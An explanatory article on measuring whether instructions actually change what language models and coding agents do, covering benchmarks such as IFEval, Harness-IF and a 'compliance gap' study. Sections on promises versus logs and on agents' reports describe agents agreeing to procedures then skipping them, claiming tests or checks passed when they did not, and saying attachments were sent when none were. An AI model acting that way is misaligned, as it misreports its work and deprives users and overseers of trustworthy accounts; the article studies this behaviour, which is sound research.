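# Instruction awareness and instruction following: measuring whether an instruction changes what a model does

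## What is the difference between recognising an instruction and following it?

In artificial intelligence research, instruction following means carrying out a written instruction. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, receive instructions as ordinary text, and they can recognise an instruction without acting on it. A model may repeat a rule word for word and then produce the same output it would have produced without the rule. Its output can also fully satisfy a rule that had no effect on it, so reading the output is not enough to tell these cases apart.

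A small experiment in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) shows the problem. McMillan gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, web-development tasks such as adding a button or reorganising a sidebar. The rule being tested, which was in a text file in the project, was that every function the assistant wrote or changed had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. (A function is a self-contained block of code, and a comment is a line the computer skips when it runs the program.) The rule was unambiguous, and a script could check whether each function followed it.

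Most people picture a model following an instruction as mentioning the rule and then doing what it says, in this case adding the marker. This was fairly rare. McMillan found an explicit acknowledgement in only 112 of the 1,150 runs that had the rule file, and in those runs 72% of the functions carried the marker.

In those runs, the assistant acknowledged the rule but wrote the other 28% of the functions as if the rule were absent.

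The assistant can also change its behaviour without mentioning the instruction. In the 1,038 runs without an acknowledgement, 63% of the functions had the marker. Anyone judging by the assistant's words alone would have concluded that it was unaware of the rule in all of these runs. Compliance was about nine percentage points higher in runs with an acknowledgement, but it also ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the coding job, so part of that gap may come from which jobs drew a comment.

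The last possibility is that the assistant already behaved as the rule asks. McMillan chose the marker to exclude this, and none of the 524 functions written without the rule file had it. Most rules ask for more ordinary behaviour. If the file had asked for descriptive function names, a competent assistant would probably have scored close to 100%, even with an empty file. In *Harness-IF*, a test of rule-following in coding agents, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) warn that an obedient agent "may simply have been going to do that anyway". They labelled 18% of their 642 rules as matching what agents do unprompted, partly by re-running tasks without the rule and partly by judgement. A single run can't reveal these cases, because a descriptive name looks the same whether or not the rule caused it.

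### Five terms

An instruction is text in a model's input that specifies what the model should do. Instruction recognition, or instruction awareness, is evidence that the model has registered the instruction. The model may restate, acknowledge or identify it, or represent it in its internal activity (the numbers it computes to produce an output). Compliance means that the output or action satisfies the instruction, whatever the reason. Default behaviour is what the model does on the same task without the instruction.

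The instruction effect is the change in behaviour that an instruction causes, measured as the compliance rate with the instruction minus the rate without it. In McMillan's matched comparison, 67.7% of functions complied with the rule file in place and none complied without it, so the effect was 67.7 percentage points. If 60% of functions had carried the marker without the rule file, the effect would have been 7.7 points.

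A model can receive, recognise or comply with an instruction without the instruction changing what it does. An instruction can be in the input and have almost no effect. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told models from the Qwen3.5 family to pick a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one reading-comprehension set, the smallest model still gave the right answer to 96% of the questions it had answered correctly under the normal instruction. The largest did so for 4%, so the wording was clear enough to follow. McMillan's unmarked functions, in runs that acknowledged the rule, show recognition without an effect, and the descriptive names show compliance without an effect.

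A model's assessment of an instruction is also a poor guide to its behaviour, because a model can identify an instruction as wrong and still be influenced by it. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested five code-writing models with deliberately incorrect instructions. The models overwhelmingly classified such instructions as wrong when asked to evaluate them, but made more errors when they had to write code under them.

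The word "awareness" causes part of the confusion. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, defines awareness, following cognitive science, as the capacity to represent and use information about a target. An assistant that recites a rule and ignores it perhaps meets half of that definition. For instructions, it seems better to treat representing and using separately, since a model can do well on a test of one and fail a test of the other.

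### Models, prompts, agents and runs

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller amounts to other words. To produce text, the software picks one token (a word or a piece of a word), adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it continues a request for a translation with the translation. An instruction affects the output by changing the probabilities of the next token. If a model writes out a check of whether it is following an instruction, it produces that check token by token in the same way, and nothing in the process guarantees that the text after the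 check will agree with it.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to get something done, such as a question, a command, or a command with a long document attached. The model's context is the prompt plus whatever it has already generated, and it conditions on all of this text at once.

A system message, or system prompt, is text that a product's developer places before anything the user types, usually out of the user's sight. It sets the model's role and tone and often contains rules. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt of Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, was 1,700 words long and included instructions to answer simple questions concisely and not to provide information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Special markers separate the system message from the user's words, but both reach the model as parts of one string. A rule in a system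 message is therefore more text for the model to condition on, unlike a check in the surrounding software, which would block an action whatever the model wrote.

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the model's requests to open a file, search the web or run a command, then adds the result to the context so the model can continue. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Agents also receive instructions from more places than chatbots do. Huang and colleagues count six: the platform's built-in instructions, the developer's system prompt, descriptions of tools, descriptions of reusable skills, project files like the one in McMillan's experiment, and the user's request.

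A run is one attempt at one task, from the first input until the model or agent stops. Anthropic calls this a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The same distinction applies to instructions, because a model can report that it followed an instruction when it did not.

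Two runs with identical inputs can differ, mainly because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so low values favour the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run should produce the same output.

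Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes several users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round sums slightly differently when the order changes, and occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

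A small difference early in an agent's run can lead to a different file, a different command and eventually a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems, repeating each configuration ten times. Runs on the same problem usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An unchanged configuration's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the repetition, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation. One agent would solve 53% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 16% of them every time.

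If an agent breaks a rule one day and follows it the next, after someone has put the rule in capital letters, the change may be due to random variation rather than the capitals. Claude Code does not let users fix the random seed, so McMillan ran every condition 50 times.

### Why an ineffective rule is a problem

Developers commonly constrain deployed systems by writing rules into the text those systems read. In September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found a new paragraph in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt ruling out guidance on making or distributing illegal substances. After asking the model about its context, he also concluded that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. Programmers write similar rules on a smaller scale for coding agents, often in a file called AGENTS.md. McMillan cites more than 40,000 open-source projects that use this format and notes that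 such a file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed its rules, so a missed rule may go unnoticed unless someone adds a separate check.

A correct result does not show that an agent followed its instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that carry out delegated tasks with tools, adds behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the final state and the final response but had broken an instruction, such as one to avoid redundant tool calls.

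An ineffective rule is harder to notice when the system satisfies it by default. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model's refusal to explain drug synthesis may have little to do with the paragraph in the system prompt that forbids it. This causes no problem while the default lasts. But someone who sees a perfect record of compliance may credit the paragraph and rely on it with another model or an unusual request where the default is different, and discover only then that it had no effect.

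Developers may be moving away from long lists of prohibitions in prompts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* (2026), Anthropic now tries to steer its Fable models more through context than through hard rules, and finds that extra instructions and examples no longer reliably help. Developers who shorten a prompt still need to know which sentences were changing what the model does, so that they can decide which to delete.

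The basic way to measure an instruction's effect is to run the same task with and without the instruction, keep everything else fixed, and repeat both versions enough times to account for variation between runs. The difference between the two compliance rates estimates the effect.

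## Can a model's own words show that it followed an instruction?

Comparing runs with and without an instruction takes many runs. Reading what the model writes takes much less work, and several common tests rely on it. Before starting work, the model may restate a rule or agree to it. It may also pick the rule out of a list or point out that it clashes with another rule. When it finishes, it usually writes a report, in which it may claim to have obeyed.

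Restating a rule shows that the rule was in the model's context and influenced at least the wording of the reply. Picking the rule out of a list shows that the model can match it to the text it belongs with, and pointing out a conflict between two rules shows that the model can relate one to the other. If the model says it obeyed, someone can check that claim against a log of what it did. At best, these statements predict compliance. They can't show what the model would have done without the instruction, because they all come from runs that contain it.

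### Picking an instruction out of a list

Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Intention of Instruction*, gave models a finished text and four instructions, and asked which instruction had produced the text. Their benchmark, IoInst, has 631 such items. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly 95% of the time in the easiest version, where the three wrong options were random, and 92% of the time in a harder version, where they resembled the right option in meaning.

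Weaker models often failed the recognition test because they didn't pick an answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, picked one of the four options on only 53% of the easy items. On the rest it did something else, such as carrying out one of the listed instructions. When it picked an option, it was right 89% of the time. Its overall score of 48% therefore mostly reflects its failure to pick an option, so a recognition score depends partly on whether the model follows the test's instructions.

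In another version, the options differed only in a detail, such as the number of words or whether the text contained a comma. GPT-4o got 49% of these right, where guessing would give 25%. This casts doubt on self-reports, because a model that can't tell which word limit a text meets can hardly report whether it kept to one. Newer models probably do better. But no IoInst score could show that a model follows instructions, because the text is already written when the model sees the instructions, so they can't affect it.

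### Noticing that two instructions conflict

Another approach is to give a model two instructions that it can't both obey and see whether it comments. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added contradictory rules of six types:

- English only, or French only
- all capitals, or all lowercase
- at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
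- at least ten sentences, or fewer than five
- certain keywords included, or avoided
- the word "like" at least five times, or less than twice

One rule went in the system message, which is meant to take priority, and the other in the user's message. The rules were also tested with their positions swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

When given a single rule, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of responses, depending on the model and on how elaborate the prompt was. When given two conflicting rules, they obeyed the priority rule far less often and seldom mentioned the conflict. The table shows the results as percentages.

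| Model | Obeyed the priority rule, all responses | Acknowledged the conflict | After acknowledging: obeyed the priority rule | After acknowledging: obeyed the other rule | After acknowledging: obeyed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 50.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 31.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 2.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 18.8 |
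| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 2.2 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 12.0 | 47.9 | 0.7 | 51.4 |

Llama-70B acknowledged the conflict most often, but then followed the lower-priority rule more often than the higher-priority one. GPT-4o almost never followed the lower-priority rule after acknowledging the conflict. The percentages are consistent with it doing so in one response out of about 144. Just over half of those responses satisfied neither rule, so GPT-4o often failed to obey the system message too. The category for responses that satisfied neither rule includes attempts to satisfy both, such as mixing capitals and lowercase or adding a translation. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's pattern comes from OpenAI training its models to rank instructions by source.

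Some of these rows are based on very few acknowledgements. If each model answered the 1,200 prompts once, Claude's row covers about 32 acknowledgements, GPT-4o-mini's about 26 and Qwen's one.

Acknowledgement is some evidence of obedience. Assuming that all the columns cover the same prompts, Llama-70B obeyed the priority rule in about 31% of the responses that mentioned the conflict and about 10% of those that did not. For GPT-4o the two rates were nearly equal. McMillan's runs with Claude Code showed a modest difference in the same direction as Llama-70B's. But in both studies, the prompts that models commented on may have been easier to obey, so the acknowledgement may not have caused the obedience.

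A model's silence about an instruction also doesn't reliably show that it failed to follow it. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever mentioned a conflict but obeyed the priority rule about three times as often as Llama-70B, which mentioned conflicts more than any other model. A model's internal activity can also reflect an instruction that the model writes nothing about.

When Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and stated in the user's message which one took priority, obedience rose to between 52% and 81%, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the low rates.

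Experimental psychologists get this kind of evidence from a question called a manipulation check. Suppose a researcher tells half the participants in a study that a puzzle is very difficult, to find out whether this makes people give up sooner. Afterwards the researcher asks them how difficult they had heard it was. A correct answer shows that the participant noticed the treatment. To find out whether the treatment worked, the researcher has to compare how long the two groups kept trying, because everyone in the treated group could pass the check and still persist as long as the others.

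The check is useful mainly when the treatment appears to have no effect. Participants who failed the check may have missed the message, while those who passed received it but did not change what they did. Similarly, when a rule has no effect on a model's behavior, an acknowledgement from the model makes it less likely that the rule was missing from the context or that the model misread it.

### Comparing promises with logs

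Promises are easiest to test when an instruction specifies a method, because the software around an agent logs each tool it uses. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) used such logs to compare what assistants agreed to do with what they did. In the main task, an assistant had to check 50 files with planted errors. Shin's example of the instruction is to "open each file individually using the Read tool—no scripts, no agents". The assistant also had a tool that could process the files in one batch.

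Shin calculated the share of sessions in which the assistant wrote that it would follow the procedure, and the share in which the log confirmed that it had:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but took the shortcut every time. Each of the six models agreed in at least 90% of its sessions, and none followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions.

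The compliance gap is how often a model agrees to follow an instruction minus how often it does so in the same runs. The instruction effect also requires runs without the instruction, so the two measures can differ. Suppose an assistant always agrees to read files one by one, does so 60% of the time, and never does so unasked. The instruction has an effect of 60 points, even though the compliance gap of 40 points looks like a failure. If the assistant always agrees but would always read files one by one anyway, the gap and the effect are both zero.

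So it matters whether any of Shin's sessions lacked the instruction. This is unclear because the paper does not print the full prompts. It summarises the four versions with short phrases: "check these files" for the plain version, "as a senior auditor" for authority, "deadline tomorrow" for urgency, and "do NOT batch read" for override. The table gives the percentage of files that each model read individually.

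| Model | Plain | Override | Authority | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

If "check these files" was the whole request, the plain sessions were uninstructed runs, and the zero is just the models' default behaviour. The override column would then show the effect of forbidding batch reading. That effect averages 65.5 points across the six models and reaches 100 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's headline.

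The evidence against this reading is that Claude agreed to a procedure ten times out of ten, which it could hardly have done if nobody had mentioned one. The plain prompt may therefore have included the instruction to read files individually. In that case the instruction had no positive effect in those 60 sessions, because a compliance rate of zero can't be higher than the rate without the instruction. But then it is odd that mentioning a deadline, which is if anything a reason to hurry, raised Claude's compliance from 0% to 100%. I would not treat the zero as settled until someone repeats the experiment with published prompts and a condition that clearly omits the instruction.

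Shin also gave the models other procedures to follow. Average compliance was 0% for reading files one by one, 4% for masking personal data before analysing it, 20% for comparing three sources individually before giving a verdict, 63% for reporting on each file before opening the next, and 97% for recording a reason for each decision. Shin attributes these differences to what training rewards, because people who rate answers like to see reasons but can't see whether the assistant read the files one at a time. If that is right, assistants may well give reasons without being told to, and the 97% could be mostly default behaviour. Testing this would require sessions without the instruction.

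When Shin removed the tools that allowed shortcuts, the share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%, averaged over three models. Two of the models reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. Removing a tool changes what the agent can do, and reading files individually may have been the only method left, so the rise doesn't show that the instruction became more effective. The shortcut tool also can't explain all of the noncompliance, because the data-masking task had no batch tool and the models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. A single message correcting the assistant partway through restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

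The study is also limited because Shin worked alone and the six models date from 2024 and 2025. The paper calls itself the first benchmark of whether assistants follow a prescribed procedure, which is doubtful because *OctoBench* (2026) was published a few months earlier. *OctoBench* tests whether coding agents obey rules that apply throughout a task, because tests of the final result can miss violations along the way.

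### Can a reader tell from the text?

Shin also makes the stronger claim that nobody can detect the compliance gap from text alone. Ten volunteers without special expertise read the text from 29 pairs of sessions and classified each as compliant, partly compliant or falsely compliant. Shin left one volunteer out of the main analysis because that person had information about the tool calls. The other nine agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions that had complied.

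The volunteers' score of zero out of 15 is strange even for guessing, since random choices among three labels would probably get a few right. They may have shared a habit, such as distrusting any assistant that said it was obeying. Six language models judging the same material did better, averaging 40% to 53% and reaching 60% at best, against about 33% for guessing. These results are preliminary and cover few items, but they suggest that the text contained some usable information.

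Shin's mathematical argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be what the assistant did, T the text it wrote, and V a reader's verdict based only on that text. The inequality is

I(B; V) ≤ I(B; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader can't extract more information about conduct than the text contains. The inequality puts no limit on how much that is.

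Suppose half of all sessions comply, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. If compliant and non-compliant sessions produce identical text, I(B; T) is zero and reading the text doesn't help. If the text indicates the right answer 80% of the time, it contains about 0.28 bits, and a careful reader can be right that often. If compliant sessions always include details that non-compliant sessions never include, the text contains the whole bit and a careful reader can always be right. The inequality holds in all three cases.

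Shin defines the thing to detect as the part of a model's conduct that the text does not predict, and assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text. The conclusion that text reveals nothing then follows almost by definition. For yes-or-no conduct, the assumption holds only if the odds of compliance are the same whatever the text says, or if the text shows with certainty whether the model complied. The argument therefore assumes, rather than shows, that text gives no partial clues.

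In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A language model answered 52.0% correctly when it read only the agents' reports, and 92.7% when it had the full record of the run. The reports therefore held a good deal of information about what the agents had done, but much less than the records did.

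The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions about their behaviour correctly. Their accuracy probably came from the record of the run, which was still in their context, since an outside reader with the same record did about as well. An agent that no longer has the record may answer much less accurately, so this result doesn't show that simply questioning an agent is enough to learn what it did. Xu and colleagues also kept only questions that the full record could at least partly answer, which favours anyone who has it.

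Two people examined a sample of the information missing from the reports. The largest share, between 55% and 59%, concerned things the reports had mentioned without enough detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database client but left out which two scripts the agent had written and what each did. A report that a check "was done" can have the same defect, because the reader can't tell whether the agent did the check the instruction required.

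### What agents leave out of their reports

Most of an agent's actions never appear in its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. These omissions are not misconduct, because summaries have to be short. But if a report doesn't mention an instruction, that is very weak evidence about whether the agent followed it.

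Some agents reported actions they had not taken. One reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) when it had only looked at existing records. How often this happens is uncertain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, so they drew no conclusion from its overall figures.

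They also compared each report with the agent's earlier plan. When agents kept to their plans, the reports matched the actions. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the sequence of steps in the report resembled the plan rather than the actions, with a correlation of about 0.55. The measure is coarse, because it reduces every step to one of six types and most reports contain few claims. Still, the result suggests that plans and reports together could mislead someone checking whether an agent followed an instruction. An agent could copy a required step into its plan, skip it, and write a report that follows the plan, so both would wrongly indicate that it took the step.

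An agent can also act on its own false report. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights said the booking was complete without checking the page, then added both flights to the user's calendar as confirmed. Another agent, told to send a new employee the staff handbook, wrote in the email that the handbook was attached but sent the email without an attachment. A check that looked only at what the agents wrote would miss both errors.

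Agents seem to break procedures mostly by skipping steps. *MANTRA* (2026) checks agents' tool calls against written procedures. Of the failed checks, 58% involved a required call that the agent never made, and 20% involved a forbidden call. Unlike a forbidden action, a skipped step leaves no entry in the log, so someone has to know what to look for to notice that it is missing.

Newer models show similar behaviour. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding-agent systems, whose models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, build complete applications from visual designs. The system prompt told the agents to study the screenshots of each page before writing it and to audit the page against the design afterwards. In 44.5% of runs there was no sign that the agent had opened a screenshot, and in 73.0% the audit was missing. In 8.3% of runs, the agent reported that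 a check had passed when it had failed. One agent's test script stopped early because a program it needed was unavailable, but the agent's closing message reported successful login and page checks.

Guo and colleagues compared systems and design materials, not prompts with and without the audit instruction. They also did not measure how often agents promised to carry out the audit, so their study does not replicate Shin's experiment. Their figures still limit how much the instruction could have raised compliance, because an instruction can't add more than the compliance rate observed with it. If 27% of runs included the audit, the instruction added at most 27 percentage points, and less if some agents would have checked their work anyway.

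## Why can a high compliance score overstate the effect of instructions?

A benchmark for instruction following gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its outputs, which avoids the problems of self-reports. The score is usually the share of instructions that the outputs satisfy. Most of these benchmarks include the instruction in every run, so the score also counts coincidental compliance, which is when the model would have satisfied an instruction without seeing it. Coincidental compliance can account for almost none of a score or almost all of it, depending on the instructions.

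### How IFEval scores a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark whose design later benchmarks followed. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more constraints. The 25 types of constraint include word limits, required or forbidden keywords, capital letters only, and no commas. For each type, a short program marks the response as a pass or a fail.

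The instruction-level score is the share of constraints that responses satisfy. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts whose response satisfies every constraint. GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level.

Strict checking sometimes rejects a good response. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, which also checks the response with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. The response passes if any of the eight versions does. This raised GPT-4's instruction-level score to 85.4%, but the looser scoring can also pass a response that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line shortens it.

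Neither score measures what the model would do without the constraint. One of the paper's example prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and adds "Use less than 487 words". The response is about eleven words long and passes, but almost any model would have stayed under 487 words without being told to. The limit is probably there because the prompts began as requests with randomly chosen constraints. The researchers then removed illogical combinations, but a very generous limit isn't illogical.

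Suppose a benchmark has 100 short factual questions, each with two constraints: the answer must have fewer than 500 words and no commas. The table gives invented compliance percentages for one model, including results from runs without the constraints, which such a benchmark normally lacks.

| Constraint | With the constraints | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 words | 98 | 96 | 2 |
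| No commas | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Average | 79 | 50 | 29 |

The benchmark score would be 79%, although a model that ignored both constraints would score 50%. Another model might write short sentences with few commas by default and comply 75% of the time without the constraints. If it also scored 79% with them, the constraints would have raised its compliance by only four points, but the benchmark would rank the two models equally.

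Counting only responses that satisfy both constraints helps here, because a model that ignored them would satisfy both at most 4% of the time. It doesn't help when a prompt's only constraint is a generous word limit. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, reports both kinds of score, and neither formula includes results from runs without the instruction.

It is easy to write constraints that a model already meets. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) does this deliberately. It collects a model's successful answers and turns their features, such as length or style, into explicit constraints, so the model has met each constraint at least once without being told to. This suits a study of how constraints interfere with solving a task, but a compliance score on the same constraints would probably reflect mostly the model's default behaviour.

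### Which instructions a program can check

Compliance scores can also mislead because they leave out some instructions. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests with no clear standard, such as writing in a funny tone. Checks on the output also miss instructions about method, such as Shin's rule about reading files one at a time.

Models may be more likely to follow rules that are easy to check. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which an agent built on GPT-4o helped people reflect on their careers. The agent kept its replies under the length cap in its instructions. The instructions also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. An IFEval-style test of this agent would have covered the length cap and missed the other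 two rules.

### Comparing two scores

Coincidental compliance can also distort the differences between scores, because default behaviour varies between models and can change when someone alters the prompt. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its IFEval score from 75.2% to 59.0%. The paper also reports that reasoning often led models to add explanations or exceed word limits. The model may have become worse at following instructions, or its answers may have become longer and broken limits that its shorter answers had met by chance. The two scores can't distinguish these explanations, because both were measured with the constraints in the prompt.

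### Harness-IF

Huang and colleagues designed Harness-IF to distinguish following an instruction from complying with it by coincidence. It has 60 programming tasks, each with several turns of conversation and 25 to 35 rules for the agent. The rules are spread across the places where agents normally find them, such as the system prompt and project files. Only 10 to 27 of the rules in each task can be scored, because the task may never give the agent occasion to follow or break the others. In total, 256 different rules were scored.

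Twelve models attempted every task three times, for 2,160 runs. Programs checked some rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged most of the rest. This produced 37,616 clear passes or fails.

To find out which rules matched default behaviour, the researchers ran tasks without the rule in question on nine models, which they call probe builds. If at least five of the nine agreed, the rule received a label: it matched the default, opposed it, or was neutral. Huang and colleagues call default behaviour a "prior", so a rule that opposes it is "against-prior". Their main new measure, against-prior accuracy, is the pass rate on these rules alone:

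AP-Acc(a) = Σ z(a, i, r) ÷ N(a)

Here z(a, i, r) is 1 if agent a satisfied rule r in task i, and 0 if it broke the rule. The sum covers all of the agent's results on against-prior rules, and N(a) is the number of those results. The table compares this score with accuracy on all rules, in percent.

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
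| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 76.7 | 71.7 | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 5.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 5.9 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

Every model scored lower on the rules that opposed the defaults (against-prior rules) than it did overall, by 5.8 points on average. The gap between these rules and the others is larger, because against-prior rules account for 52% of the verdicts and so lower the overall score too. If that share was about the same for every model, the average pass rate was about 72% on the against-prior rules and 84% on the others, a difference of 12 points.

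Claude Opus 4.7 came first on both measures. Three pairs of adjacent models swapped ranks: GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 with GLM-5.1, and Seed-2.0-Pro with StepFun-3.5. Haiku and GLM were almost level on all rules but more than three points apart on the against-prior rules. These swaps are weak evidence about the particular models, because the scores are too uncertain to separate any two adjacent models. When a model repeated a task three times, its highest and lowest scores differed by 15.6 points on average, more than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

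The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where all 12 models had a clear pass or fail on the same rule, in the same task and round. They resampled the tasks to estimate uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the gap was above zero for every model.

### Problems with against-prior accuracy

Against-prior accuracy is still a score from instructed runs. Unlike the instruction effect, it doesn't subtract what the same model does without the rule. Suppose a model lists the files it changed in 40% of runs by default, and in 75% when a rule requires it. If most of the probe builds rarely list the files, the rule is labeled against-prior, and it contributes 75% to the model's score although its effect is 35 points. Huang and colleagues had the runs without the rules, but used them only to assign labels.

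Those labels describe a group of models, but individual models have different defaults. With a threshold of five out of nine, up to four probe builds may already follow an "against-prior" rule by default. Seven of the 12 scored models were not among the probe builds, so their defaults are partly guessed. The average gap was 5.6 points for those seven and 6.1 for the other five, which suggests that using some models in both roles did not create the gap.

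Of the against-prior verdicts, 44.1% rely on labels from runs without the rule and 46.5% on labels that people assigned by judgement. The origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. When Huang and colleagues used only rules whose labels they could recover from the probe runs, the average gap grew from 5.8 to 11.8 points. Requiring seven of the nine probe builds to agree reduced it to 10.2. So the gap doesn't seem to come from the labels people assigned. The 11.8 figure isn't directly comparable with 5.8, though, because this subset has hardly any neutral rules and mostly contrasts rules that oppose the defaults with rules that match them.

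The judge is a more serious source of error. A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge on a sample, the two agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts, not much better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.163). One model's pass rate fell by 40 points under the new judge and others' rose by 33. An earlier version of the automatic scoring had agreed with human reviewers 69% of the time. A score of 78.6% is therefore hard to interpret in absolute terms.

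However, the gap doesn't depend on the judge. On the 5,013 verdicts that programs reached alone, it was positive for all 12 models and averaged 13.1 points, compared with 5.8 in the full set. Part of the increase occurs because only 19% of these verdicts concern against-prior rules, so those rules lower the overall score less. The difference between against-prior rules and the others is also larger, at roughly 16 points compared with 12.

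Rules that oppose a model's defaults may also be harder to follow for other reasons. Every scored rule in the user's own message opposed a default, and models satisfied only 54.5% of them, compared with at least 73.6% of the rules in every other location. Something about those rules or their position may have made them difficult, though excluding them would reduce the average gap only slightly, to about five points. Models also satisfied 90.6% of rules that merely stated a preference or gave permission, but only 76.0% of outright requirements and prohibitions. Rules of the first kind may match defaults more often, but they are also easier to satisfy. The gap is good evidence that ordinary scores include coincidental compliance, but it doesn't measure how much.

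### Benchmarks that report a baseline

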